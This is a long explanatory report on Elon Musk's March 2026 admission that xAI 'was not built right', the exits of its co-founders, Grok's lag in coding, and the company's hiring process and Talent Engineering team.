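# Elon Musk's statement that xAI "was not built right" and his review of rejected job candidates

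## What did Musk say about xAI in March 2026?

xAI is an artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk launched in 2023. Its main product is Grok, a family of language models (AI systems that read and write text) and the chatbot that runs on them. On Thursday 12 March 2026 Musk, who also runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, wrote on the social network X that xAI "was not built right first time around" and so was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". He added one more sentence: "Same thing happened with Tesla."

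Some hours later, Musk posted again about hiring. Business Insider's *Elon Musk says xAI missed talented candidates* (2026) quotes him offering "my apologies" to the talented people whom xAI had refused "an offer or even an interview" over the past few years. He wrote that he and Baris Akis were "going through the company interview history and reaching back out to promising candidates". Akis headed Talent Engineering, a small xAI recruiting team that reports to Musk and is made up of people with engineering backgrounds.

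Many reports treat the two posts as one. NDTV (2026), for example, quoted the first, then directed readers to "the post" and displayed the second. The mix-up matters a little because it turns two remarks into one argument. The posts came so close together that a reader could fairly suspect Musk thought turning away good candidates was what had been wrong with xAI's foundations, but he did not write that.

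### When he posted, and in answer to what

Musk published the first post on Thursday, March 12. Business Insider and Bloomberg Law's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026) both give that day, and Tangermann, in *Elon Musk Says He's Epically Screwed Up at xAI*, specifies the afternoon. Electrek's *Musk admits xAI 'not built right'* (2026), published on Friday, dates the admission a day late, to "today". Asianet Newsable's *TSLA Stock Loses Steam* (2026) helps to rule out Friday, because it already covered the post when it appeared at 8:10 on Friday morning Indian time, which was 10:40 on Thursday evening in New York.

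The order of the posts is clear, but the apology is harder to date. Business Insider dated it to Friday morning and Tangermann to the early hours of Friday, while TechCrunch dated it to Thursday. Time zones probably explain the difference, since a post made between midnight and 3 a.m. on Friday in New York would still fall on Thursday night in California. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits xAI Was Built Wrong and Announces New Hiring Push* (2026) embeds a copy dated 13 March, but it shows no time and so doesn't settle the question.

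The first post was a reply. Jason Ginsberg, a senior employee of Cursor, which makes the AI coding tool of the same name, had announced on X that he was joining SpaceX and xAI. According to The American Bazaar, one user called the move a "fractional Cursor acquisition", and Musk made his remark about foundations in the same exchange. Molla's *Musk says “xAI was not built right” amid executive departures, Cursor hires* also describes the remark as a response to a post about the Cursor hires, Ginsberg and his colleague Andrew Milich. Musk therefore made his best-known statement about the state of xAI in passing, and it seems unwise to read each word as carefully as one would read a prepared announcement.

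Most journalists nonetheless took Musk's statement as a comment on departures, which is understandable given the bad news about xAI that preceded it. Guodong Zhang, a co-founder who ran xAI's image generation product, announced the same Thursday that he had left. Business Insider reported that day that another co-founder, Zihang Dai, had left earlier in the week. On Wednesday, Musk had told an audience at the Abundance Summit, a technology conference, that "Grok is currently behind in coding" and that he was late because he had come from a company meeting about how to overtake competitors in coding.

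The apology may also have been a reply. The embedded copy ends in a shortened link of the kind X adds when one post quotes another, but the press coverage doesn't explain the link. Reactions were mixed. Tangermann quoted a YouTuber who wrote "It's that bad eh". The American Bazaar found that many users welcomed a second look at old candidates, including one who had apparently dealt with xAI before and felt "a bit screwed" by the experience.

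### The company and its owners

Musk founded xAI on 9 March 2023 with eleven AI researchers, according to Wikipedia's article *xAI (company)*, and announced it publicly on 12 July. Igor Babuschkin, formerly of Google DeepMind, was chief engineer. xAI aimed to compete with established developers such as OpenAI and Google. Musk had warned about the dangers of AI for years and had recently called for a pause in its development. Fortune (2023) noted at the launch that xAI's website listed Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, as an adviser. xAI began as a public-benefit corporation, a legal form that commits a company to a public purpose alongside profit, but had dropped that status by May 2024.

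Grok came out at the end of 2023. Musk said he meant it to be "anti-woke", in response to what he saw as the missteps of rival chatbots. Fortune (2024) called xAI a late entrant and cited an estimate of around 100 employees in mid-2024, so the company Musk proposed to rebuild in 2026 had been small for much of its existence.

Its ownership then changed twice, with Musk on both sides of each deal. In March 2025 xAI bought X, the former Twitter, which Musk already controlled. In early February 2026 SpaceX agreed to buy xAI, which became a wholly owned subsidiary. Axios' *SpaceX deal for xAI puts Elon Musk to the test* (2026) treated the purchase as a complication for SpaceX, which was preparing to go public. Musk made his March criticism of xAI on X, which xAI owned, less than six weeks after he had announced the sale to SpaceX.

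### How many co-founders had left

Musk started xAI with eleven other people. When he wrote the first post, nine of them had left or were leaving: Babuschkin, Dai, Zhang, Kyle Kosic, Christian Szegedy, Greg Yang, Tony Wu, Jimmy Ba and Toby Pohlen. Manuel Kroiss and Ross Nordeen remained. Business Insider and Fortune (2026) both used this count.

Kosic, one of the founders, had left by June 2024, when Fortune reported that the rest of the original staff still appeared to be in place. Six of the nine departures came between January and the middle of March 2026. Electrek's description of the founders leaving "in rapid succession" fits those six departures better than all nine.

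Other outlets gave different totals, mostly because they were unsure whether to count Musk as a co-founder. If he is included, there were twelve co-founders, of whom nine had left and three remained. Tangermann took these figures from Bloomberg. The Decoder's *Elon Musk admits xAI "was not built right first time around"* also starts from twelve and names Kroiss and Nordeen as the two who had stayed alongside Musk.

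The figure of "10 of 12" in Electrek's subheading almost certainly mixes the two counting methods. It includes Musk in the twelve founders but subtracts only the two others who remained, so it counts Musk among the departed. The article itself names only nine people who had left. The Next Web also reported that ten of twelve had gone, and Gizmodo wrote that two remained of the twelve who founded xAI alongside Musk, when there had been eleven.

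The same ambiguity explains a figure from the month before. On 11 February, Fortune's *X-odus* (2026) reported that half of the founding team had left. Six departures are exactly half if Musk is counted among twelve founders, but slightly more than half of the eleven others. Pohlen, Dai and Zhang then left, bringing the number of departures to nine.

Within about two weeks of the posts, the remaining founders were leaving too. Kroiss, who led the team responsible for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a language model), told people in March that he was leaving. Nordeen left on Friday 27 March, after which none of the eleven remained, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026). Gizmodo reported the same news but counted twelve founders, this time correctly, because it included Musk, the only one still there.

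### What Musk did not specify, and what reports added

Musk did not say in either post what was wrong with xAI's foundations. He could have meant its management, its hiring, its models, or the software and computing equipment behind them, and each would need a different fix. Musk, who had founded the company and was its chief executive, also did not say who was responsible. xAI did not immediately give Fortune a comment.

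Musk also did not say how many candidates the review would cover, when he and Akis would contact them, or what would make a candidate promising. He apologised both to people who had interviewed without getting an offer and to people who had never got an interview, but he proposed to search the "interview history", which would not include the second group unless xAI files applications in the same place. Business Insider referred to old résumés, which would cover everyone who applied, but Musk did not describe the records that way.

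Reporters filled these gaps in various ways, and some of what they supplied has since circulated as Musk's own words.

Some of the details that outlets added are minor. HRKatha, a trade publication on personnel management, limited the apology to people whom xAI rejected in its first round of hiring. Musk wrote of "the past few years", which covers roughly all of xAI's history, since the company was only three years old. SightsIn Plus, another such publication, reported that Musk said he would go through the records "manually", but Musk did not say this. Outlets give Akis different job titles, including operations chief in IBTimes UK and HR head in The American Bazaar. *Elon Musk Admits xAI ‘Wasn’t Built Right’* (Sherry, 2026) calls him head of Talent Engineering, which fits best with Business Insider's description of him as a member of the talent engineering team.

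Asianet Newsable made a bigger change in its headline, which has Musk admitting that Tesla "was not built right first time". Musk wrote those words about xAI. He also wrote that the same thing had happened at Tesla, which strongly suggests that Tesla had needed rebuilding too, but he did not say which period he meant.

The Next Web wrote that Musk had declared "for at least the second time" that xAI must be rebuilt from the foundations. The nearest earlier event seems to be a reorganisation on 11 February. *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that he divided the company into four areas: the Grok chatbot and its voice product, coding, video generation, and Macrohard, a project for an AI agent that does office work on a computer. He presented that plan as a way to move faster. At a meeting the same month, according to Electrek, he also suggested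 that some people suit the early stages of a company better than the later ones. Both remarks describe a company outgrowing its original arrangements. In March he said instead that xAI had been built badly from the start, a more damaging account that there is little sign he had given before.

Musk said that xAI as a whole "was not built right". AI Productivity's *xAI Scraps Its AI Coding Tool Again*, citing TechCrunch, applied the phrase to an earlier version of the company's coding tool. Musk was replying to news of two hires from a coding company, but he did not say in either post whether xAI's coding tools worked. He had discussed coding the day before at the Abundance Summit, where he said only that Grok trailed its competitors and that he expected to pass them.

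The most misleading addition came from SightsIn Plus, which reported that Musk had admitted to problems of "bureaucracy and middle management" that stifled innovation. Musk wrote nothing like this in either post. The complaint closely resembles one from Benjamin DeKraker, a former member of the xAI team that worked on human-made training data, who responded to Musk on X. In posts that Sherry reported, DeKraker wrote that "they filled xAI with middle managers and busybodies". He also suspected that people at the company had hidden many of its basic problems from Musk until very recently. DeKraker says his managers reprimanded him for asking the public how to improve Grok. He may well be right about xAI, but this is a former employee's opinion, and Musk did not endorse it in his posts that week.

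## What had gone wrong at xAI?

DeKraker's complaint about middle managers is one of several accounts of what went wrong at xAI. Musk had offered his own in February, and current and former employees told reporters that pressure and upheaval from the top were to blame. By mid-March 2026, nine of the eleven co-founders had left or were leaving, Grok trailed its rivals at writing software, and Macrohard, the project from which Musk expected most, had stalled. The employees' account seems to fit these events best, but it relies heavily on anonymous sources and explains less well why Grok fell behind at coding.

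### The co-founders and engineers who left

Kyle Kosic left first, in April 2024, when xAI was about a year old. In *One of the original employees at Elon Musk's xAI has left*, Mathews (2024) took the date from Kosic's LinkedIn profile. Kosic, who had worked on the large computing systems behind xAI's models, returned to his former employer, OpenAI. Neither he nor xAI explained why. xAI had featured him prominently in a slide deck for investors. About a month after he left, it announced that it had raised $6 billion.

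The next three exits were spread over eleven months. According to Fortune, Christian Szegedy, a former Google engineer, left in February 2025. Fortune reported no reason for his departure. Igor Babuschkin, the chief engineer, left in August to start a venture capital firm, and Greg Yang, who had come from Microsoft, left in January 2026 for health reasons.

Then two co-founders resigned. Tony Wu, who led the team working on reasoning (getting models to work through a problem in steps), announced his exit late on Monday 9 February. Jimmy Ba, who led research and safety, announced his on Tuesday. Wu wrote that it was time for his next chapter and "a small team armed with AIs can move mountains". Orland (2026), in *Grok-maker xAI loses another co-founder*, read that as a possible hint, since xAI reportedly had 1,200 employees by March 2025. Ba thanked Musk and promised to stay close to the team.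 The Next Web (2026) connected his exit with demands to improve the performance of xAI's models.

Toby Pohlen, the head of Macrohard, announced his departure late on Thursday 26 February. Sen (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's xAI Loses Half Its Founders As Toby Pohlen Steps Down* that Pohlen planned to rest, write down what he had learned and think about what to do next. Zihang Dai, a researcher, left in the second week of March, and the press reported no reason for his departure.

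Guodong Zhang announced his exit on 12 March. Two people familiar with the decision told the Financial Times that he had told colleagues he was leaving after Musk blamed him for problems with the coding product and took away his main duties. The Sun Daily's *Musk ousts more xAI founders as AI coding effort falters* (2026) carries a Reuters summary of the Financial Times report. Haotian Liu, who had worked closely with Zhang, also left, according to Bloomberg Law.

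Zhang, the head of image generation, probably took the blame for coding because he worked on that too. *Elon Musk Reveals xAI's Insane Supercluster & SpaceX Moon Mission Secrets* (2026) is a transcript of a company meeting from February. Many names in it are garbled, but the speaker listed as "Gone" is very likely Zhang. He says that he works on coding with "Macro", very likely Manuel Kroiss, and the talk then turns to the image team.

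Most of the reasons the co-founders gave publicly for leaving were friendly or personal. Those reasons are weak evidence about conditions at xAI, because people who hold shares in a company have an incentive to leave politely.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain*, reported that "about a dozen senior engineers" had also left before Dai and Zhang. Many of these departures became public in February. Fortune counted at least six researchers who left in the few weeks before 11 February, and Newser's *Musk Responds to a Mass Exodus at xAI* counted at least seven technical staff who had left since the start of the year. Both counts relied on the employees' own posts, and xAI confirmed none of the seven departures. Over the previous year, xAI had also lost its general counsel, its chief financial officer and its head of product engineering.

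Losing a dozen people could matter even at a company of more than a thousand, because very few of xAI's employees did the central work of training its models. At the February meeting, one engineer recalled that the pretraining team had about 15 members when xAI built Grok 3, and that perhaps seven of them worked on the training system itself. A company that depends on such small teams can lose much of what it knows when a handful of people resign.

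### The February reorganisation

Musk responded to the exits of Wu and Ba on 11 February. In a post that Dataconomy (2026) reproduced, he wrote that the reorganisation "unfortunately required parting ways with some people". The wording suggests he dismissed at least some of those who left, though he did not say whom.

Musk explained this more fully at the company meeting, which xAI filmed and published. He said that the few dozen people at a start-up can all talk to each other, but a company of several hundred needs more structure, and he compared this to an embryo growing organs and limbs. This led to his remark about people who suit the early stages better, and he thanked those who had left for getting xAI that far.

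Babu and Hu of Reuters listed the people Musk put in charge of the four new areas. Aman Madaan took Grok's main model and voice product. Kroiss took coding and the software xAI uses to train its models. Zhang took Imagine, the image and video generator, and Pohlen took Macrohard. Kroiss, Zhang and Pohlen were all co-founders. Pohlen was gone after 16 days and Zhang after about a month.

At the meeting, Musk told staff that a technology company's speed matters more than its present position, and that xAI was moving faster than any other company: "No one's even close." He said xAI had reached first place in voice, image and video generation, and forecasting. Four weeks later, in March, he posted that the company had been badly built from the start.

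He may have learned something in those four weeks, but the meeting is poor evidence of what he believed in February because it was also a recruiting event, and several presenters asked viewers to apply for jobs. Theo Wayt of The Information had reported a week earlier that Musk was unhappy with Grok's progress, and after Wu and Ba resigned he expected more senior people to leave.

### Why coding mattered so much

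Coding agents, which write, run and correct software with little supervision, were bringing AI companies new revenue very quickly in early 2026. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released its agent Claude Code to the public in May 2025. By February 2026 it was selling at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year, which Anthropic (2026) wrote was more than double the rate at the beginning of January.

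Claude Code made up about 18% of Anthropic's total sales, which were running at $14 billion a year, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026). These figures don't support the claim, sometimes made, that coding agents are the main source of revenue for AI companies. Coding as a whole must have brought in more, because programmers also paid to use Claude through other companies' tools, such as Cursor.

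Even 18% of Anthropic's sales was a lot of money by xAI's standards. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) reports that the part of SpaceX that contains both X and xAI took in $818 million in the first quarter of 2026, a rate of about $3.3 billion a year. One Anthropic product was selling at roughly three quarters of that rate nine months after its release.

Coding agents also help a company build its next model. At the February meeting, the engineer in charge of coding, very likely Kroiss, said that his team ran Grok for hours at a time to check that complicated changes to the training system worked. He described this as a path on which each generation of the model trains the next. If he was right, a company with a weak coding agent sells less and also has worse tools for catching up.

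Other remarks by the same engineer suggest, apparently without his meaning them to, that xAI was late to give coding its full attention. He said colleagues had tried for some time to persuade him to use coding models, but he "wasn't really convinced" until recently, when the models began to write decent code. He then announced that xAI was "doubling down on coding". By then, Claude Code had been on sale for nine months. One engineer's views don't establish the company's strategy, but Musk had just put him in charge of coding.

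Some of xAI's developers wrote code with Claude, through Cursor, until Anthropic cut off their access in January 2026. Sherwood News' *Anthropic cuts off xAI’s access to its models for coding* quotes an email in which Wu, who left a month later, told his team that they would lose some productivity, but that the loss "rly pushes us to develop our own coding product / models".

xAI seems to have depended on Claude in another way as well. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI reportedly trained its coding models on Claude outputs*, which follows a report in The Information from June, describes months of distillation, a method in which a developer trains one model on the answers of another. According to that report, xAI's engineers carried on after January through personal accounts and an intermediary service. Distillation is a cheap way to get close to a rival, but it is not an obvious way to pass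 one.

### How far behind Grok was

There are few good measurements of how far Grok lagged its competitors in coding. The Next Web's *Elon Musk is tearing xAI down to build it back up. Again* reports that employees told the Financial Times that Grok trailed Claude Code and OpenAI's agent Codex on coding benchmarks, but gives no scores.

AI Scroll's *Half of xAI's Co-Founders Have Left as Internal Exposures Reveal Grok's Crisis* gives scores from SWE-bench, a test in which a model has to repair real faults in existing software. Vals AI, an independent tester, measured 58.6% for Grok, while xAI reported between 72% and 75%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79.2%, which is higher than even xAI's own figure for Grok. The article doesn't give the version of Grok or the dates of the tests, so part of the gap may be due to the Grok result coming from an older model. It also misdates one of Musk's posts by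 a year.

Grok did better on Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for the one they prefer. The same article reports that Grok 4.1 ranked first there. Because the ranking is based on which answers people like in conversation, Grok could lead it and still be the wrong choice for a programmer.

The forecaster Peter Wildeford made a broader estimate in March 2026, using benchmarks and press reports. He judged that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were roughly level, with xAI and Meta about seven months behind them and the leading Chinese developers nine months behind. Teslarati (2026) reported the estimate and Musk's reply of 14 March that xAI would "catch up this year".

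Musk had already conceded at the Abundance Summit on 11 March that xAI was behind in coding, and said it aimed to catch up by the middle of the year. He also called Grok the best model at predicting things. TeamDay's *Elon Musk* (2026) summarizes the conversation, and The Decoder also reported the mid-year target.

Musk's target for Grok's coding model had slipped. At the February meeting he expected it to be "state-of-the-art in two to three months", or between mid-April and mid-May. A month later he was aiming for the middle of the year. In his reply to Wildeford he allowed until December, but he was discussing xAI's models in general, so this was not quite a second delay.

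Bloomberg's *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* (2026) reported in April that some SpaceX engineers had been slow to adopt Grok for technical work because rival products were better at it, and that some xAI employees were coding with Claude. Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, but their account is plausible because Wu had written in January about how losing Claude would hurt his team.

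### How Macrohard stalled

Musk told the February meeting that Macrohard, whose name is a joke about Microsoft, would probably become xAI's most important project. He argued that many of the world's most valuable companies produce nothing physical, so an AI that could do all of such a company's computer work could in principle reproduce the company. He had Macrohard's name painted on the roof of a data centre.

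Two leaders of the Macrohard project left in February, according to Business Insider's *XAI's Macrohard project stalls as Tesla ramps up a similar AI agent*. Musk then put Pohlen in charge, and Pohlen left 16 days later. Nearly two dozen engineers also left the project or moved to other teams, more than a dozen of them shortly before the report. Some may be among the dozen senior engineers in Quiroz-Gutierrez's count, so adding the two figures could count people twice. Molla mentions an apparent hiring freeze in *Tesla accelerates AI agent push as xAI’s Macrohard falters*. By mid-March, xAI had reportedly put Macrohard on "pause".

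Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes Macrohard's pause to the loss of talent. That is probably part of the reason, since few projects would survive three changes of leader in a month. But Business Insider also reported that the team had trouble scaling the system and that Musk had criticised its progress. People often leave a project because it is going badly, so the exits may be as much a result of Macrohard's troubles as a cause of them.

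Musk may also have come to prefer the design of Digital Optimus, a similar agent that Tesla was working on. Macrohard learned from screenshots and worked step by step, while Tesla's agent reportedly processes the screen continuously, much as the company's driving software processes the road. If he did prefer Tesla's approach, the pause was at least partly a choice between two of his companies.

### The audit by SpaceX and Tesla

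On Friday 13 March, the day after Musk's post about foundations, the Financial Times reported that he had brought "fixers" from SpaceX and Tesla into xAI. They audited the staff's work and dismissed several people whose work they judged inadequate. SpaceX did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about the report.

According to the same report, the remaining employees complained that the upheaval was hurting morale and keeping xAI from reaching its potential. Researchers were still leaving, some because Musk's "extremely hardcore" demands had burnt them out and others because rivals had offered them more. Vahid Kazemi, a researcher who quit shortly before SpaceX bought xAI, was one of the very few people who complained under their own names. Newser repeats his comments to NBC about working 12-hour days.

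The public record supports the complaint about upheaval. Between March 2025 and March 2026, xAI merged with X, became part of SpaceX, reorganised into four areas and went through the audit, and Musk then announced on X that it was being rebuilt.

The audit is better evidence of Musk's view of xAI than of the quality of its staff. Managers from a rocket company or a carmaker can see whether people finish what they promise, but they may be less able to tell a bad research idea from a good one that has not worked yet. The press reports don't indicate what standard the managers applied.

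### Three explanations

Some public evidence supports Musk's explanation from February that some people suit only the early stage of a company. Wu wrote about the power of small teams as he left. Kazemi argued that a small AI company can grow faster than "a trillion-dollar space company", and at least three of the engineers who left were starting something together.

Musk's explanation fits other departures badly. Kosic left when xAI had around 100 employees at most, and he went to a larger company. Pohlen and Zhang fit it even less well. Musk chose both to run parts of the reorganised company, presumably because he thought they suited it, but neither stayed much longer than a month. A mismatch between people and the company's stage also doesn't explain why Grok was behind in coding. Musk had a motive to make the exits sound orderly, because he was preparing to take SpaceX public. By March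 he was giving a different explanation.

Money may explain some of the February exits without anyone being at fault. Field (2026), in *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?*, notes that xAI's shareholders reportedly received $250 billion in new shares through the SpaceX deal, which gave the employees among them the means to start their own companies. Employees who had long intended to leave might well have waited for the deal.

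The employees blamed pressure and constant change from the top, and their explanation fits the timing best. Six co-founders left in the roughly ten weeks that included the sale to SpaceX, the reorganisation and, most likely, the audit. The explanation also fits the reported treatment of Zhang, the turnover at Macrohard and the complaints of burnout. One of two former employees who spoke to Field said that leaders disagreed about which features to put first and that the infighting sometimes delayed progress. Both described a company that was always catching up with OpenAI and others, and the other former employee said that xAI would not try anything that had not been done before. Both also objected to its neglect of safety.

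Nearly all of this comes from anonymous sources. The Financial Times and The Verge, for which Field wrote, reached similar conclusions separately, which makes the account more credible, but they may have shared some sources. People who leave a company unhappy are also more likely to talk to reporters. The upheaval was partly a response to weak products: Musk was unhappy with Grok before he reorganised xAI. Pressure from the top may have made the coding gap worse, but xAI's late start on coding agents seems a simpler explanation of how it opened, and the evidence for that comes from a meeting that xAI itself published.

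DeKraker says people inside xAI hid its problems from Musk. Unlike most of the critics, he gives his name, and one part of his story, his resignation, is well documented. In February 2025 he posted a personal ranking of AI models for coding that put the unreleased Grok 3 below several of OpenAI's models. xAI told him to delete the post or lose his job, and he resigned. By his account, the company objected because he had acknowledged that Grok 3 existed, although xAI and Musk had both discussed it in public. Musk replied to his resignation announcement, "That's weird." Windows Central's *Elon Musk says it's "weird" that an xAI engineer was forced to* (2025) includes the exchange.

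At least once, xAI tried to make an employee take down a frank comparison of Grok with its rivals at coding, and Musk seemed not to know about it. That was 13 months before he said publicly that Grok was behind. But this is one incident, and DeKraker had been gone for more than a year when he said he suspected that people had kept Musk uninformed until very recently.

There is also evidence that Musk could see much of xAI's work directly. He had criticised Macrohard's progress, and one of Field's sources said that xAI made many release decisions in a group chat that included Musk and the whole company. But Field's other source said, "You survive by shutting up and doing what Elon wants." If employees behaved that way, bad news might not have reached Musk even if he read the chat every day, and the managers DeKraker blames would not have been the only reason.

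## How did xAI choose its staff?

If xAI's job advertisements are accurate, its engineers made most of the decisions Musk apologised for. For years the company told applicants that technical staff, not recruiters, would judge them, and it gave them a short series of tests, almost all of them technical. xAI began changing how it recruited at least four months before the apology, although the tests seem to have stayed much the same.

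### From application to offer

On 11 March 2026, the day before Musk's first post, xAI advertised a job in London working on how its models reason. The advert, *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), is probably the best guide to xAI's hiring process at the time. Applicants sent a CV and a "statement of exceptional work" describing the best things they had done. If the team liked what it read, one of its members asked the applicant some basic questions in a 15-minute phone interview.

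Candidates who passed the call had four interviews, which xAI called technical. In the first three, they wrote code in a language of their choice, solved a systems problem live, and presented their past work to a small audience. The fourth was a "meet and greet with the wider team".

These steps had barely changed in almost two years. An xAI advertisement for a product engineer from around June 2024 listed the same ones, down to the 15 minutes. The company had about 100 employees then and more than a thousand by 2026. Interviewers can easily compare notes in a company of 100, but that is much harder in one ten times the size, so different teams may well have come to apply different standards.

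Some teams used different tests. xAI's advertisement for engineers to build the infrastructure behind its coding agents added two further coding rounds and a system design session. *Exceptional Engineer*, its advertisement for a job on AI coding tools, lists only two technical interviews and a discussion of a past project before the meeting with the team. Both advertisements are undated, so the difference may reflect a change over time. xAI aimed to finish the main process within a week for both jobs.

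Another xAI advertisement, from about June 2024, said that "xAI does not have recruiters" and that a member of the technical staff read every application. xAI's *Careers* page, still online in June 2026, says only that the company "generally" does not use recruiters for assessments. xAI did not tell applicants who made the final decision on an offer or whether Musk was involved.

There is a good case for having engineers read applications, because they can tell whether the work described in a statement is exceptional and most recruiters can't. But xAI's engineers did this on top of very long hours working on its models. Without knowing how many people applied, it is hard to say how much attention each application got.

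According to a University of Miami guide for applicants (2026), the first call lasts 15 to 30 minutes, and the engineer may send a candidate to a different team. One person who applied to the platform team ended up with the safety team this way, so a poor fit with one job did not always mean a rejection. The guide describes the call as the closest thing in the process to a behavioural interview, though it does not go deeply into values. The guide dates from May 2026, two months after the apology, but closely matches the earlier advertisements.

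Some of the people Musk apologised to had not got "even an interview". Under this process, xAI had rejected them based on a CV and a statement they wrote themselves. They could easily have included strong engineers who described their own work badly.

### Where the staff came from

xAI hired at least 40 former Google employees between its founding and August 2025, at least 19 of them in 2025, according to a count by The Information. The count relied on profiles and posts on LinkedIn and X, so the true number was probably higher. A person with direct knowledge of xAI said it had also recruited aggressively from Meta, Amazon and ByteDance, the parent company of TikTok.

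According to the article's headline, xAI relies on former Google talent. The forty former Google employees make up only about 3% of xAI's 1,200 employees, so the headline is fair only if they did a disproportionate share of the important work. They quite possibly did, since so few people trained xAI's models.

xAI also took people from Tesla. When a Tesla manager moved to xAI in 2024, some Tesla shareholders worried that Musk was draining one of his companies to fill another. Musk replied that the alternative was losing people to OpenAI. "It was either xAI or them," he wrote, in a post that Fortune (2024) quoted. He called the competition for AI staff the "craziest talent war" he had ever seen.

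The same article cites Naveen Rao, head of generative AI at the software company Databricks, who thought that perhaps only a couple of hundred people in the world were highly qualified to train large language models. If Rao was even roughly right, turning many of them away would have left xAI with few comparable candidates.

It is less clear whether xAI paid enough to attract them. Fortune reported that median pay at OpenAI was $925,000. In mid-2024 xAI was offering engineers a base salary of $180,000 to $370,000, and some later advertisements offered up to $440,000. But xAI also offered shares on top of salary, so the gap may have been much smaller than it looks.

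### What Musk said he looked for

In May 2024, a day after xAI announced it had raised $6 billion, Musk invited people to join the company if they believed in its mission of understanding the universe. He wrote that this required pursuing the truth "without regard to popularity or political correctness". In *Elon Musk is recruiting xAI staffers*, Hetzner (2024) took this to mean that people who disagreed with Musk's politics need not apply.

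Hetzner's reading goes further than the post does. Musk asked for belief in a mission, and the xAI advertisements described here include no questions about politics. Still, some engineers may have read the post as Hetzner did and decided not to apply. Musk could not find them by reviewing rejected candidates, because xAI would have no record of them.

Musk described his hiring methods more fully in February 2026, about five weeks before the apology, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe. According to Patel's transcript, Musk asks candidates for bullet points that show exceptional ability, not necessarily in the field where they would work. He said that if the interviewer is not impressed after 20 minutes of conversation, "you should believe the conversation, not the paper".

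Musk was speaking about his companies in general, but xAI's process looks a lot like his method. The statement of exceptional work corresponds to his bullet points, and the short call to his conversation. But xAI used the written application to decide who got a call. Musk's advice protects a company from candidates who look better on paper than they are, but it doesn't help candidates whose applications undersell them.

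Musk also admitted to two mistakes, which Munis (2026) reported in *‘Don’t look at the résumé’*. Musk had "fallen prey" to the idea that someone from Google or Apple would succeed immediately, which he called the "pixie dust" problem. He had also given too little weight to "goodness of heart", which he now lists alongside talent, drive and trustworthiness. He believes a company can teach a new employee about its industry but can't change these traits.

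Musk did not say when he made either mistake, or at which company, so his remarks can't safely be read as an admission about xAI, although xAI was hiring a lot of people from Google. His point about character fits xAI somewhat better. No step in its advertised hiring process was designed to test whether a candidate was a good person, unless the meeting with the wider team was. If Musk had come to think that character mattered more, he had not yet changed the advertised process to match.

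### Talent Engineering

By the time Musk apologised, xAI had been trying for months to recruit differently. On 24 October 2025 it advertised for people to join Talent Engineering, which it described as a new team and "a small, elite unit reporting directly to Elon". The advertisement, *Talent Engineer* (xAI, 2025), offered between $120,000 and $240,000 a year, plus shares. *xAI Is Paying Up to $240,000 a Year for This Job* (Shibu, 2026) brought the team to wider attention in January 2026.

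Talent engineers were to begin each search by asking who "the absolute best people in the world" were for the role. They would then design a way to find and attract those people, and handle the hiring themselves from start to finish. xAI told them not to expect to find the best people on LinkedIn alone, and suggested referrals, events, competitions and online communities.

xAI wanted people with an engineering background for this work, ideally people who had built things since childhood. They did not have to write code every day, but they had to be comfortable with "vibe coding" (telling an AI system what program to write) and to understand technical ideas quickly enough to judge candidates. Their own selection was less technical: an application, a 30-minute call, a presentation and a final visit to the office.

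Despite the elite job description, a talent engineer could start on less than an ordinary recruiter, though the talent engineer's maximum pay was higher. xAI's *Technical Recruiter* (2026), an advertisement from 24 February for a more conventional recruiting job, offers $130,000 to $210,000.

The recruiter advertisement also shows how far xAI had moved from its position in 2024. The company now wanted recruiters with at least five years' experience of technical recruiting, and their duties included assessing candidates. Conventional recruiting probably began earlier, because xAI had already mentioned a recruiting team when it advertised for talent engineers in October. xAI had therefore dropped its rule against recruiters before Musk apologised, and it was still advertising for technical recruiters in Memphis on 13 May, after the apology.

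Both recruiter advertisements list experience with Greenhouse, software for tracking job applicants, as an advantage. Companies normally use it to store applications and interviewers' notes together. If xAI did the same, Musk and Akis could probably also look up applicants who were never interviewed, though Musk mentioned only the "interview history".

The candidate review was an odd task for Talent Engineering. xAI had set up the team to seek out the best people in the world for each job, but the review started with applicants whom xAI's engineers had turned down. The two approaches would lead to the same people only if xAI had been rejecting some of the best candidates in the world, which Musk seems to have suspected.

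### Baris Akis

Akis grew up in Istanbul and studied computer science at Stanford University, where he started and sold a business that automated web development. He then co-founded Human Capital, a venture capital firm, and became its president. According to an older Human Capital biography, he had personally advised more than 500 software engineers on career decisions and pay negotiations.

Human Capital began as what it called "a venture firm and talent agency", representing engineers much as agents represent athletes and actors. It was an early investor in the defence company Anduril and wrote the first cheque for Brex, a financial technology company. Wellfound's *Human Capital careers* lists more than $1.3 billion in total committed capital and a community of more than 5,000 people. The firm's work with engineers would be a good reason for Musk to want Akis's help with hiring.

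The two men had been close since at least early 2025. Musk was then leading the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting effort, and wanted to hire Akis there. Akis was a permanent resident of the United States but not a citizen, and American law generally bars non-citizens from federal jobs. Two people familiar with the decision told The Atlantic that Trump's advisers had refused. One said that hiring a foreigner to help shrink the government's American workforce would send a confusing message while the White House was deporting people. Musk accepted the refusal, according to The Independent's summary of the report, *Musk wanted to hire a non-citizen to work at DOGE*. Neither Akis nor the White House responded to The Atlantic's request for comment.

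Outlets gave Akis different titles. The most plausible is head of Talent Engineering, since Musk chose him to share the candidate review. VC Beast, a directory of investors, lists him on that team but not as its head. The American Bazaar is probably wrong to call him head of HR, because xAI distinguished Talent Engineering from its recruiting team, and recruiting is only one part of HR.

### Working for xAI and for Human Capital

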